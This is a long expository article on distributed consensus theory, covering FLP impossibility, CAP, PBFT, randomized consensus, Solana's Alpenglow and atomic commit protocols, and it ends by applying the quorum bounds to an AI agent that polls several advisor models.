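Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987), examined 32 combinations of assumptions to find which ones cause the impossibility. Consensus remains impossible if the only change is to make the processes run in lockstep. If processes can receive a message and broadcast a reply in a single step, however, consensus is possible despite any number of crashes, given either a fixed limit on delivery time or a guarantee that messages arrive in the order they were sent.

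They explain the pattern by asking whether crashes can hide the critical event from the survivors. In the voting example, when A is silent, B and C can't tell which of two messages reached it first. If all three advisors received every broadcast in the same order, B and C would know what A had seen first. The advisors could even skip the majority vote and all adopt the first vote to arrive.

The impossibility also depends on when processes crash. Fischer and colleagues give a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and none crashes later, even though nobody knows in advance which ones are dead. With seven processes, each live process announces itself and waits to hear from three others. It then sends out a list of those it heard from, and waits for the list of every process it learns about. From these lists, all live processes identify the same core group of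 at least four and apply the same rule to that group's votes. Waiting is safe because any process that has sent a message will keep working.

### What is lost

The theorem rules out a guarantee of termination, but a protocol can still preserve agreement in every run by waiting whenever the outcome is in doubt. A protocol could instead guarantee termination by having each member follow its own vote immediately, but members might then reach different decisions.

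There are possibilities between these extremes. Gilbert and Lynch's *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012) describes k-set agreement, in which the group may end up with as many as k different answers. It is solvable in an asynchronous system if and only if at most k − 1 processes can crash. If one of seven advisors may crash, the group can always narrow seven proposed payment dates to two, but not always to one. This doesn't help with a yes-or-no question, where two answers mean no agreement at all. For numerical questions, Lynch and others found asynchronous algorithms that bring everyone's answers as close together as desired by repeatedly discarding extreme values and averaging the rest.

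The theorem also gives no probability for the endless run, which requires the order of deliveries to be unfavourable forever. Danezis, Komatovic and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model*, call such a schedule a "highly unlikely counterexample". They prove that if the network picks the sender and recipient of the next delivered message at random, a deterministic protocol with n = 3f + 1 always keeps agreement and decides with probability 1. They also say they know of asynchronous protocols with no source of randomness that have run for long periods on ordinary networks without losing liveness.

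That reassurance depends on the network not tending to delay exactly the messages that matter. Aspnes cautions that assumptions of random scheduling may not be justified in practice, and someone who controls the network could violate them deliberately. In *Effectively Nonblocking Consensus Procedures Can Execute Forever*, Constable (2011) showed that the endless run can be computed for any deterministic protocol that always has some way to reach a decision. In principle, a protocol's provable correctness therefore makes it possible to build what Constable calls an "undefeatable attacker" against it.

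Fischer and colleagues end their paper by writing that their theorem does not show that such problems "cannot be 'solved' in practice". They call for models with more realistic timing assumptions and for less stringent requirements, such as termination with probability 1. Researchers have since used timing assumptions and random choices to get round the theorem.

### Network partitions and the CAP theorem

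The 1985 theorem assumes that the network loses nothing. Real networks sometimes split into parts that cannot communicate, which is called a partition. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (2002), made this precise and proved it for a service that stores a single value. The result is known as the CAP theorem, and its three terms have the following meanings:

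- Consistency means that the service behaves as if one machine handled all requests, one at a time.
- Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance means that both guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages.

To prove this, suppose two data centres each hold a copy of a payment's status, "approved", and the link between them fails. A manager changes the status to "blocked" at the first centre, which must confirm the change because the service is available. An agent then asks the second centre for the status. No message about the change has reached it, so it is in the same state as if the manager had done nothing. It must eventually answer "approved", which is wrong.

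Gilbert and Lynch prove that if servers in an asynchronous network must always answer eventually, they cannot confine wrong answers to periods when messages are lost. A wrong answer comes after a finite time, and the messages that seemed lost could all arrive later, so the same wrong answer can occur when no message is lost. If servers have timers and every message either arrives within a known time or is lost, they can detect losses and guarantee correct answers as long as none occur. During a partition, they still cannot guarantee that every request eventually gets a correct answer.

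In their 2012 essay, Gilbert and Lynch present the theorem as one instance of a general tradeoff. Consistency is a safety property and availability is a liveness property, and they state that an unreliable distributed system cannot have both. Taken literally, this is too broad, because whether the tradeoff can be avoided depends on the kind of unreliability. The Byzantine generals' algorithms achieve both safety and liveness despite traitors, provided n > 3f and messages arrive on time.

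The essay also describes how designers choose between the two. Google's Chubby, a service that other programs use for coordination, keeps its data consistent and stops responding if a partition leaves it without a working majority. Akamai's web caches always respond, but sometimes with an old version of a page. An airline can vary the balance, accepting somewhat outdated seat counts while a plane is nearly empty and requiring fresher ones as it fills. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), such tradeoffs were known in the 1970s, before the theorem, and attracted new attention when commercial websites began to spread their data over long distances.

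The two theorems are easy to confuse, but they concern different tasks and different faults.

| | Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem | CAP theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Agree on one value | Read and write one shared value |
| Fault | One process may crash, but no messages are lost | Messages may be lost, even if no process crashes |
| Who must finish | At least one process | Every working server that receives a request |
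| Effect of timers and a known limit on delays | Consensus becomes possible | Both guarantees hold only while no message is lost |
| What causes a stall | A crash at the wrong moment, or an endless series of unfavourable deliveries | A partition, for as long as it lasts, if the service insists on consistency |

Gilbert and Lynch note that neither the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem nor the CAP theorem directly implies the other. The CAP theorem assumes that messages can be lost, so it does not apply to a network that delivers every message. Conversely, three or more processes can maintain a shared value in an asynchronous network even if one of them crashes, although they cannot guarantee consensus. Consensus is harder than maintaining a shared value, so the CAP theorem does imply that consensus is impossible when partitions can last forever.

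The practical risks also differ. The endless run in the 1985 proof requires message timing to stay unfavourable forever, and one favourable sequence of deliveries can end it. A partition causes problems without such a coincidence, because as long as the link between the two data centres is down, the second centre must either risk giving the agent an outdated answer or keep the agent waiting.

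## Protocols with proofs: safety always, progress when messages arrive in time

The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem applies when message delays have no limit. Protocols can get round it by assuming partial synchrony, which Dwork and colleagues defined in two versions in 1988:

- **Unknown limit:** Some limit Δ on message delay always holds, but nobody knows its value.
- **Eventual limit:** Everyone knows Δ, but it holds only from some unknown moment on, the global stabilization time. Before then, messages may arrive late or never.

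"Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony" describes the difference between three timing models as a game between a protocol designer and an adversary. In a synchronous system, the adversary names Δ, the limit on message delay, and the designer then writes a protocol for it. If the limit is unknown, the designer must write the protocol before the adversary names Δ. If the limit holds only eventually, the adversary names Δ, the designer writes the protocol, and the adversary then chooses when Δ starts to hold.

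Dwork and colleagues make each round of messages slightly longer than the one before, so the rounds eventually become long enough for every message to arrive, whatever Δ is. Guessing a value for Δ would not work, because a guess that is too low may soon make every participant count as faulty.

The eventual limit on message delays only has to hold long enough for the group to decide, so the protocol doesn't need a network that stays punctual forever. With signed messages, n participants decide within 4(n + 1) rounds after the network stabilizes, or 32 rounds for seven participants, and the network can then fail again.

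A protocol that solves consensus in this model stays safe even if the network never stabilizes, but it is guaranteed to terminate only if messages arrive in time.

### How many participants are needed

Dwork and colleagues worked out the smallest group that can tolerate f faults in a partially synchronous system and compared it with the known results for synchronous systems.

| Type of fault | Synchronous | Partially synchronous |
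|---|---|---|
| Crash | f | 2f + 1 |
| Omission | f | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, with signatures | f | 3f + 1 |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

An entry of f means that the protocol works no matter how many participants fail. Signatures help only in the synchronous column. To see why they don't help under partial synchrony, suppose a protocol for 3f participants tolerates f Byzantine faults with signatures. Divide the participants into three groups of f, called P, Q and R, and consider three scenarios.

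- **Scenario A:** Everyone has input 0, and R has crashed. P and Q must decide without R, say within an hour. They must choose 0, because R may be working but slow, in which case nobody is faulty and validity requires 0.
- **Scenario B:** Everyone has input 1, and P has crashed. By the same reasoning, Q and R choose 1, say within two hours.
- **Scenario C:** P has input 0 and R has input 1. Both work correctly, but messages between them take more than two hours. Q is Byzantine and behaves towards P as in scenario A and towards R as in scenario B.

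P cannot tell scenario C from scenario A before it decides, so it chooses 0, while R cannot tell scenario C from scenario B and chooses 1, which violates agreement. Q signed the contradictory statements with its own keys, so it forged nothing. In a synchronous system, P and R could wait long enough to compare those statements, but here they don't know how long to wait.

The entry for crashes follows from a similar argument with two groups. If half the participants stop responding, the other half cannot tell whether the first half has crashed or is cut off and making its own decision.

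### Quorum arithmetic

Protocols that work with 3f + 1 participants rely on quorums. Let q be the number of votes needed to settle a decision. Two quorums have 2q places between them and the group has only n members, so at least 2q − n members belong to both. If that number is greater than f, at least one shared member is correct and will not vote for two conflicting decisions. Safety therefore requires:

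2q − n > f

Up to f members may never vote, so progress requires that the others be enough for a quorum:

q ≤ n − f

The first condition gives 2q > n + f and the second gives 2q ≤ 2n − 2f. Both can hold only if n + f < 2n − 2f, which simplifies to n > 3f. For example, q must be 3 with four members and one possible fault, and 5 with seven members and two possible faults.

If members can only crash, one member shared by any two quorums is enough, because no member votes twice. Safety then needs only 2q > n, and the same calculation gives n > 2f, as in the table.

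### One request through Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, used such quorums to build a replicated file system. Their protocol, PBFT, keeps copies of a service on 3f + 1 machines called replicas, which must execute the same requests in the same order. One replica leads during each period, called a view, and leadership rotates with each new view.

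Suppose four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, keep a ledger of accounts, and one of them may be Byzantine. Replica 0 leads view 0. A client sends it a signed request to transfer some money, and the protocol proceeds as follows:

1. **Pre-prepare:** Replica 0 gives the request a sequence number, say 57, and proposes it to the other replicas.
2. **Prepare:** Each of the others tells everyone that it accepts the proposal, unless it has already accepted a different request as number 57 in this view. A replica is prepared once it has the proposal and matching messages from two replicas other than the leader. It may count its own message.
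3. **Commit:** Each prepared replica tells everyone that it is prepared. A replica that has three such messages, including its own, executes the transfer once it has executed all earlier requests.
4. **Reply:** Each replica sends the result to the client, which accepts it when two replicas agree. At least one of those two must be correct.

If replica 3 is silent throughout, the other three can still complete every step.

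The prepare step stops a dishonest leader from assigning number 57 to two requests in the same view. Each request would need the support of three replicas. Any two groups of three out of the four replicas share at least two members. At least one of these shared members is correct and supports only one request.

The commit step ensures that the decision survives a change of leader. Suppose replica 0 sends its commit message only to replica 2 and then falls silent. Replica 2 has commit messages from replicas 0, 1 and itself, so it executes the transfer. Replica 1 has only two commit messages, and replica 3 has not yet received the proposal. The client has only one reply, so it sends its request to all the replicas. The change of leader then goes as follows:

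1. Replicas 1 and 3 have timers running, because they know of a request that they have not executed. When the timers expire, both replicas stop working in view 0 and ask everyone to move to view 1. Each attaches proof of the requests it has prepared. Replica 2 joins them once it has both messages.
2. Replica 1, which leads view 1, collects three of these view-change messages, including its own.
3. Replica 1 announces the new view and forwards the three messages as evidence. If they prove that a request was prepared under some number, replica 1 must propose that request again under the same number. It fills any gaps with requests that do nothing. The other replicas check its work against the evidence.

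The messages from replicas 1 and 2 prove that the transfer was prepared as number 57. Any other three messages would also have been enough, because replica 2 could execute the transfer only after at least two correct replicas had prepared it, and any three of the four replicas include at least one of those two. Even a malicious new leader therefore could not give number 57 to another request.

If the new leader also fails to make progress, the replicas move on to the next view and wait twice as long before giving up on it. The timeouts eventually exceed the real delays, unless the delays keep growing faster than the timeouts. A single Byzantine replica cannot keep forcing leader changes, because a change requires requests from at least two replicas. It can prevent progress in the view it leads, but a correct replica leads the next one.

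If a timeout is too short, the replicas change leaders unnecessarily, but they never execute conflicting requests. Castro and Liskov contrast this with the earlier systems Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on timing for safety. In those systems, an attacker could break safety by slowing down correct replicas until the others expelled them as faulty, without taking control of them.

Castro and Liskov formalized the protocol in a separate memo, *A Correctness Proof for a Practical Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Replication Algorithm* (1999). The protocol's safety property, which the CAP theorem calls consistency, is that the service behaves like a single machine. Safety does not stop a client with permission to change a file from filling it with garbage, which every correct replica will then store.

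In tests, the replicated file system was only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. The tested software did not yet change leaders, so this figure describes normal operation rather than performance under attack.

### Separate tolerances for safety and liveness

PBFT uses one number, f, for both safety and liveness, but the quorum conditions allow the two to differ. Let t_S be the largest number of Byzantine participants with which safety still holds, and t_L the largest number with which liveness still holds. For quorums of size q:

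t_S = 2q − n − 1

t_L = n − q

t_S + 2t_L = n − 1

Requiring one more vote raises t_S by two and lowers t_L by one. The table shows three choices for a group of 100.

| Votes required (q) | Faults tolerated for safety (t_S) | Faults tolerated for liveness (t_L) |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 33 | 33 |
| 80 | 59 | 20 |
| 100 | 99 | 0 |

If a decision requires votes from 67 of the 100 participants, the group can tolerate the usual share of faulty participants, just under a third, for both safety and progress. If it requires all 100 votes, two conflicting decisions are possible only if every participant is faulty, but a single silent participant can stall the group.

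No other voting scheme can improve on the bound n > t_S + 2t_L in a partially synchronous system. If n were at most t_S + 2t_L, the participants could be divided into groups P, Q and R, with at most t_L members in each of P and R and at most t_S in Q. In scenarios A and B, at most t_L participants are faulty, so the others must decide. In scenario C, at most t_S are faulty, so safety should hold, but P and R decide differently.

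*Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (Neu, Sridhar and colleagues, 2023) argues that people who make large payments may reasonably prefer safety, because downtime may cost them less than a double spend, in which someone spends the same money twice. Operators can also often end a stall by removing the faulty replicas, while a safety violation has already happened by the time anyone notices it.

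### Letting each client choose

In PBFT, all clients have to accept the same quorum size. In *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) keep a fixed quorum for the replicas but let each client decide how many votes it requires before treating a transaction as final. A client might accept a $5 payment at the standard threshold but wait for more votes on a $1 million payment, because more replicas might conspire to reverse it.

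They also distinguish "alive-but-corrupt" replicas, which try to break safety but otherwise help the group make progress. Such faults are plausible in a blockchain, where a double spend can be profitable, while a stall usually earns an attacker nothing and can cost replicas their fees. These replicas count against t_S but not t_L. If the replicas use a quorum of 70% and a client waits for 80%, the client can tolerate 20% Byzantine replicas and nearly 30% more that are alive but corrupt. The bound n > 3f still holds, because it concerns replicas that may attack both safety and liveness.

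However, the design gives cautious clients less safety than the table above shows. Suppose the replicas use a quorum of 67 out of 100 and a client waits for all 100 votes. The client is safe against 66 faulty replicas, not 99. An attacker who controls 67 replicas can supply a whole quorum for a conflicting history, and correct replicas may then follow it and add their own votes.

Neu and colleagues close this gap with an extra round of voting. Once a correct replica considers a history final, it locks that history permanently and never votes for a conflicting one in the extra round. Clients count only the votes from this round. One client can then choose tolerances of (33, 33) while another client of the same system chooses (99, 0).

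The guarantee covers only clients whose assumptions are correct. Suppose 50 of the 100 replicas are Byzantine. Two clients that wait for 80 and 90 votes will never accept conflicting payments, although they may wait forever. A client that waits for only 67 votes may accept a payment that conflicts with theirs.

To measure how much this caution delays finality, Neu and colleagues applied their rule to votes recorded on the Ethereum blockchain between March and July 2023. With a 99% quorum, 95% of blocks became final within 30 minutes, 60% longer than under Ethereum's own rule. But clients would have been safe even if 98% of the replicas were Byzantine, instead of 33%.

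The delay was longer during an outage. On May 12, 2023, a software bug took many replicas offline at about 17:20. Ethereum's own rule, which requires about two thirds of the votes, began confirming blocks again at about 18:30, but the 99% rule stalled until about 20:50.

### Accepting fewer malicious participants for speed

Solana, another blockchain, has made a different trade. It switched to a protocol called Alpenglow on October 21, 2026, according to the Solana Foundation's *Alpenglow* (2026). The target time for finalizing a transaction is about 150 milliseconds, down from 12.8 seconds. Participants, called validators, have votes weighted by their stake, the money committed to them. A block becomes final after one round of voting if validators with 80% of the stake vote for it, or after two rounds if validators with 60% do so in each.

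In *Alpenglow*, Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2025) call the protocol's fault tolerance "20+20", meaning up to 20% of the stake may be malicious and another 20% unresponsive. This fits a quorum threshold of 60%, which allows up to 40% of the stake to be silent but means that two quorums may overlap by as little as 20%.

Two blocks can both reach 60% of the stake only if validators with at least 20% vote for both, so safety depends on malicious validators having less than 20%. The Solana Foundation explains that two blocks can never both reach 60% because that would require 120% of the stake to exist, but this is true only if nobody votes twice.

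Finishing in one round requires the 80% threshold. *Odontoceti* (2025) describes Alpenglow as a protocol for n = 5f + 1, with 4f + 1 votes needed for one round or 3f + 1 in each of two. Suppose there are six equal validators, one of them malicious, and a block becomes final with five votes. Anyone who later hears from five of the six hears from at least four who voted for the block, of whom at least three are honest. Those three are a majority of the five, so the final block can still be recognized. With four validators and a threshold of three votes, however, someone who heard from three might find only one honest vote for the block.

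*Odontoceti* quotes Solana's argument for accepting a lower fault threshold, that running a thousand malicious validators would probably require billions of dollars in stake. This is reasonable for attackers who have to buy their votes, but it does not cover a bug in software that many validators share. Solana's validators all had to run software based on the same program, Agave, to take part in the switch.

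### Flipping coins

All of these protocols need messages to become punctual at some point. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, showed that a group can do without any assumption about timing if its members flip coins. His protocol for crashes works whenever n > 2f. Each participant starts with a value of 0 or 1, and every round has three steps:

1. Each participant sends its value to everyone and waits for n − f values, including its own.
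2. If more than n/2 of those values are the same, the participant proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it sends a message saying that it has no proposal. It then waits for n − f of these second messages.
3. A participant that receives more than f proposals for a value decides on it. One that receives at least one proposal adopts the proposed value for the next round. One that receives none flips a coin to choose its next value.

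Agreement holds regardless of chance. Two values cannot both have a majority, so all proposals in a round are for the same value. If one participant decides on a value, at least f + 1 participants proposed it. Every other participant waits for messages from all but f participants, so it receives at least one of those proposals and adopts the value. In the next round, they all start with the same value and decide on it.

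The group needs the coins to break a deadlock. Suppose A and C want to approve a payment, B wants to reject it, and one of the three may crash, so each waits for only two values, including its own. If A and C each hear from B before they hear from each other, none of the three sees a majority and all of them flip coins. The three coins match a quarter of the time, and when they do, the group decides in the next round regardless of message order. The chance that the coins fail to match 20 times in a row is about 0.3%.

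An adversary who controls the network and sees each coin flip as it happens can do better than this by choosing which messages to delay. Ben-Or's theorem states that the group decides with probability 1 even against that adversary. His short paper gives no proof, but Aguilera and Toueg (2012) published one for the crash protocol almost three decades later, in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*.

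Terminating with probability 1 is weaker than a guarantee that every run ends. A run can still go on forever if the coins never match at the right moment, but the probability of this is zero. There is also no deadline by which the group is certain to have decided. In practice, speed is the more serious problem, because the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the group, though it stays constant if f grows no faster than the square root of n.

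According to *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024), a shared coin can speed up Ben-Or's method significantly. Participants who flip separately must all happen to get the same result, which is unlikely in a large group, whereas those who use a shared coin always do.

Ben-Or's protocol for Byzantine faults has stricter thresholds and needs n > 5f. A participant proposes a value only if more than (n + f)/2 of the values it has received agree. Even if all correct participants start with the same value, up to f of the n − f values that a participant receives may be false, leaving as few as n − 2f true ones. This number must exceed (n + f)/2, which gives n > 5f. Ben-Or did not know whether this was the best possible bound. Later randomized protocols reduced it to n > 3f.

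Coin flips cannot reduce it any further, although they avoid the limit in the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem. The adversary in that theorem's proof builds an endless run by calculating in advance what each message delivery will lead to. It cannot predict future coin flips, and eventually they land in a way that settles the outcome.

The proof of n > 3f does not require the adversary to predict anything. In scenario C, the Byzantine group Q can flip its own coins and behave towards P as correct participants would in scenario A, and towards R as they would in scenario B. P cannot use its coins to determine which scenario it is in. If P almost always chooses 0 in scenario A and R almost always chooses 1 in scenario B, they will almost always disagree in scenario C.

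## Transaction commit: a studied rule that requires every participant's approval

Since the 1970s, databases have committed a transaction that changes data on several machines only if all of them vote yes. The approval threshold is k = n, and the default action is to discard the changes.

Suppose a transfer takes $500 from an account on machine A, adds it to an account on machine B and enters the payment in a ledger on machine C. If A installs its part and B discards its own, $500 disappears. The machines must therefore all install their changes permanently (commit) or all discard them (abort). *A Formal Model of Crash Recovery in a Distributed System* (Skeen and Stonebraker, 1983) lists four reasons why a machine might abort: a machine fails, the network fails, the user cancels, or two transactions are each waiting for the other to finish.

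### The requirements

Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman (1987), in the textbook chapter *Distributed Recovery*, define the atomic commit problem by five conditions:

- **AC1:** All machines that reach a decision reach the same one.
- **AC2:** No machine can reverse its decision.
- **AC3:** A machine can commit only if every machine voted yes.
- **AC4:** If every machine votes yes and nothing fails, the decision is to commit.
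- **AC5:** If all failures are repaired and no new ones occur for long enough, every machine eventually decides.

AC1, AC2 and AC3 are safety properties and AC5 is a liveness property. AC4 rules out the useless protocol that aborts everything.

If every machine votes yes but something fails, the conditions allow either a commit or an abort. A suspected failure is enough to justify an abort, even if the suspected machine was only slow, because Bernstein and colleagues count a reply that misses its time limit as a communication failure. A stricter rule would require a commit whenever all machines work and vote yes, however late their messages are. Gray and Lamport (2004) explain in *Consensus on Transaction Commit* that typical transaction systems cannot meet that requirement because they have to tolerate occasional long delays.

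### Two-phase commit

The standard protocol, two-phase commit, puts one machine in charge as coordinator. If A coordinates the transfer, the steps are:

1. A asks B and C to vote.
2. B and C each send A a vote. A machine that votes no aborts immediately.
3. If both vote yes and A also agrees, A commits and tells the others to do the same. Otherwise A aborts and tells them to abort.
4. B and C carry out A's decision.

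Each machine saves a yes vote to disk before sending it, and A saves a commit decision to disk before announcing it. If a machine crashes and restarts, it can then read its saved vote or decision.

A machine can abort without consulting anyone until it votes yes. After that, it can no longer do so, because the others may have relied on its vote and committed. It also cannot commit yet, because another machine may have voted no. Bernstein and colleagues call the time between voting yes and learning the outcome the machine's uncertainty period.

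The effect of a crash depends on which machine falls silent and when.

| Run | Who falls silent | What the others do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, before voting | A stops waiting, aborts and tells B | Abort |
| 2 | C, after A has received its yes vote | A and B also vote yes, so both commit | Commit, which C learns of when it restarts |
| 3 | A, after B and C have voted yes | B and C wait for A's decision | Stall until A restarts |

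In run 1, A can safely abort because no participant can have committed without C's vote. When C restarts, it finds no yes vote on its disk and aborts too. In run 2, C finds its yes vote and has to ask the others for the outcome, but the others don't have to wait for it.

In run 3, B and C cannot tell whether A crashed before or after deciding. If A has already committed and taken the $500, B and C would violate AC1 by aborting. If A crashed without voting yes, they would violate AC3 by committing. B and C can ask each other, but this helps only if one of them has heard the decision or has not yet voted.

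While they wait, B and C keep the affected records locked, so other transactions cannot use them. Skeen and Stonebraker considered this unacceptable for many applications, because one unreliable machine can make data on reliable machines unavailable. Bernstein and colleagues, however, wrote that such stalls were rare enough in most applications that almost every system they knew of used some version of two-phase commit.

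No commit protocol can remove the uncertainty period, because each machine would have to cast its vote and learn all the other votes at the same moment. If a machine loses contact with the rest during this period, it has to wait. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that any commit protocol can leave a machine waiting if communication can fail.

### Three-phase commit

However, if communication never fails, a protocol can avoid stalls as long as at least one machine keeps working. In *Nonblocking Commit Protocols*, Skeen (1981) explained that two-phase commit can stall because one machine can commit while another is still uncertain. If the first machine then crashes, the second cannot tell whether it committed.

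Three-phase commit adds a step. After collecting the yes votes, A tells B and C to prepare to commit, and waits for both to acknowledge this before it commits. Nobody commits while a working machine is still uncertain. If A crashes, B and C compare what they have received:

- If either has been told to prepare, every machine must have voted yes. That machine makes sure the other is prepared too, and both commit.
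- If neither has been told to prepare, A cannot have committed, so both abort.

Run 3 therefore ends in a decision. But Skeen assumes that the network never fails and that it reliably reports which machines have crashed. Skeen and Stonebraker use a related model in which every message arrives within a fixed time unless something has failed. They acknowledge that this is idealized, because it excludes timeouts caused by a machine that is working but slow.

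If the network fails, three-phase commit can violate safety without any machine crashing. Suppose all three machines vote yes, and C is cut off just before A's instruction to prepare reaches it. Only B acknowledges the instruction, so A treats C as crashed, and A and B commit. C receives no messages, treats A and B as crashed, and aborts, so the $500 has moved but the ledger has no record of it.

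Bernstein and colleagues also describe a version of three-phase commit in which a machine can decide only after contacting a majority. This version preserves agreement when the network splits, but machines outside the majority must wait. Bernstein and colleagues report that three-phase commit was not used in practice. Even without failures, it needs five rounds of messages, compared with three for two-phase commit.

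### Paxos Commit

Gray and Lamport's Paxos Commit protocol keeps the unanimity rule but replaces the single coordinator with 2F + 1 coordinators, of which up to F may crash. It stores the votes using Paxos, Lamport's consensus protocol for machines that may crash but do not send false messages. Late messages can delay a decision but cannot cause a wrong one.

Each participant sends its vote to the coordinators, and the vote is settled once F + 1 coordinators have recorded it. The transaction commits if and only if every participant's settled vote is yes. One coordinator acts as leader and announces the outcome.

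Suppose F = 1, so there are three coordinators, and C stops responding around the time it votes. The leader queries the coordinators for their records and needs replies from two of them.

- If neither has a vote from C, at most one coordinator can have recorded it, so the vote is not settled. The leader proposes an abort on C's behalf.
- If one of them has a yes vote from C, the third coordinator may have it too, so the vote may already be settled. The leader must propose yes again.

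If the leader crashes, another coordinator takes over and asks the same questions. Two coordinators may both act as leader, but this does no harm because each attempt to settle a vote is numbered, and a coordinator that has joined one attempt will not take part in a lower-numbered one. Gray and Lamport criticize earlier efforts to repair two-phase commit on this point, complaining that Bernstein and colleagues never explain what a machine should do when two others both claim to be the leader.

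The protocol reaches a decision if F + 1 coordinators work, one of them is the sole leader, and messages between them arrive on time for long enough. Some condition like this is unavoidable because the Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem also applies to transaction commit. When F = 0, there is one coordinator, which must not fail, and Gray and Lamport show that the protocol is essentially two-phase commit.

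Gray and Lamport only sketch their argument that Paxos Commit is correct, but it relies on rigorous proofs of Paxos itself. They also checked the safety of Paxos Commit by computer, on configurations they describe as too small to reveal subtle errors.

The extra protection requires relatively few additional messages. For a transaction with five participants, tolerating one failed coordinator takes 17 messages instead of 12 if the coordinators run on the participants' own machines. According to *Consus* (2016), Google's Spanner database instead keeps two-phase commit but uses Paxos to make every participant fault-tolerant.

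### Vetoes and stalls

Paxos Commit does not make transactions more likely to succeed. C can still prevent every transfer by voting no each time or by crashing before it votes. Gray and Lamport write that fault tolerance here means only that one process's failure does not prevent a decision, which may well be to abort.

A participant that causes an abort vetoes the transaction without stalling it. Vetoes and stalls are failures with different consequences, and they need different remedies.

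| | Veto | Stall |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A participant votes no, or its vote never arrives | Participants have voted yes but cannot learn the decision |
| What the requester learns | The payment was not made | Nothing |
| Locked records | Released | Still locked |
| Is it safe to submit a new request? | Yes | No, because the first payment may have gone through |
| Remedy | Answer the objection, or repair or replace the participant | Restore the coordinator, or use several from the start |

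A participant that always votes no blocks every commit, even if coordinators are added. A unanimous yes vote does not prevent a stall, since run 3 stalled after B and C had already voted yes.

Transaction commit can require unanimity without letting one silent participant stall the protocol. Unlike a consensus rule with a quorum of all n members, it requires unanimity only to commit. An abort needs no votes, so the protocol can abort promptly when a vote is missing.

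An agent that needs all seven of its advisors to approve a payment can likewise decline it if one of them misses the deadline. A stall can still occur if approval commits an advisor to something. For example, if the treasury advisor sets the money aside when it approves and the agent then crashes, the advisor cannot tell whether the payment went out, so it does not know whether to release the money. Several coordinators could prevent this stall, but no protocol can guarantee that the agent will act if an honest advisor keeps objecting.

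### Participants that lie

Two-phase commit, three-phase commit and Paxos Commit all assume that machines fail only by stopping. Under Byzantine faults, a faulty coordinator could send a commit message to B and an abort message to C. Replacing the coordinator with a group that runs a Byzantine protocol such as PBFT prevents this. In 1983, Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein, in *Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery*, used Byzantine agreement to remove the stall from transaction commit, though this required more messages.

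A lying participant is harder to deal with. It can vote yes and then not install its part of the transaction, however reliably the coordinators record its vote. Herlihy, Liskov and Shrira (2019), in *Cross-chain Deals and Adversarial Commerce*, conclude that nobody can guarantee an all-or-nothing outcome among parties who may cheat. For trades across several blockchains, they replace it with three weaker requirements:

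- **Safety:** Every party that follows the protocol ends up with an outcome it considers acceptable, even if all the others cheat.
- **Weak liveness:** No asset of such a party stays locked up forever.
- **Strong liveness:** If every party follows the protocol and is willing to trade, all the transfers happen.

In their main example, Bob sells theatre tickets to Alice, a broker, for 100 coins, and she resells them to Carol for 101. Programs on two separate blockchains hold Bob's tickets and Carol's coins in escrow. Each program releases its asset to the new owner if it receives a yes vote from all three parties in time, and otherwise returns it.

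A vote might reach one blockchain just before the deadline and another too late, so the protocol gives votes more time when someone forwards them, as Lamport and colleagues' algorithm does for signed orders. If Δ is the longest it can take for the parties to notice a change on a blockchain, a vote with one signature must arrive within Δ, one with two signatures within 2Δ, and so on. Anyone who sees a last-minute vote release their own asset then has time to forward that vote and claim what they are owed.

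This protocol meets all three requirements only if messages arrive on time. Suppose Bob collects the coins, and an attack knocks Alice and Carol offline before they can forward his vote to the ticket blockchain. Bob then gets the tickets back and has the coins as well. Formally, this does not violate safety, because Alice and Carol missed the deadline and so did not follow the protocol. Herlihy and colleagues recommend making Δ long enough that keeping someone offline for its duration would be too expensive.

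Their other protocol tolerates late messages by having everyone vote on a shared ledger, which 3f + 1 machines can maintain. The deal commits if every party's yes vote appears on the ledger before any vote to abort. A party that has voted yes but no longer wants to wait can therefore still try to withdraw, and the order of the votes shows whether it was too late. B and C could not do this in run 3, because only A's records could show whether the transfer had committed. Strong liveness, however, holds only while messages arrive on time. *Feasibility of Cross-Chain Payment with Success Guarantees* (2020) likewise states that no protocol can offer it under partial synchrony, so a slow network can still make a deal fail even when every party is honest and willing.

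## What the theorems imply for one agent with several advisors

An agent that polls seven advisors decides alone, and the advisors only report to it. The bound n > 3f does not automatically apply here, because it comes from the Byzantine generals' problem, in which the generals must all reach the same decision.

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, carry it over anyway. They propose that several AI models vote on each critical decision, and suggest 3f + 1 models to tolerate f faulty ones, even if a separate component counts the votes. If that component is reliable, fewer models may be enough.

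The number of advisors needed depends on what the agent must guarantee. Suppose the agent follows its rule and never crashes, and up to f of its n advisors are Byzantine. The others are honest, and each sends one verdict, approve or reject, which eventually arrives. The conditions in the table follow from elementary arguments, not from published theorems about agents.

| What must hold despite f ≥ 1 faulty advisors | No limit on delays | Known limit on delays |
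|---|---|---|
| The agent acts only if an honest advisor approves, and does act if all honest advisors approve | n > 2f | n > 2f |
| It also answers every request with yes or no | n > 3f | n > 2f |
| It never acts against an honest objection, and does act if all honest advisors approve | Impossible | Impossible |
| Several copies of the agent, any of which may crash, always give the same yes or no | n > 3f | n > 2f |

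### Acting on k approvals

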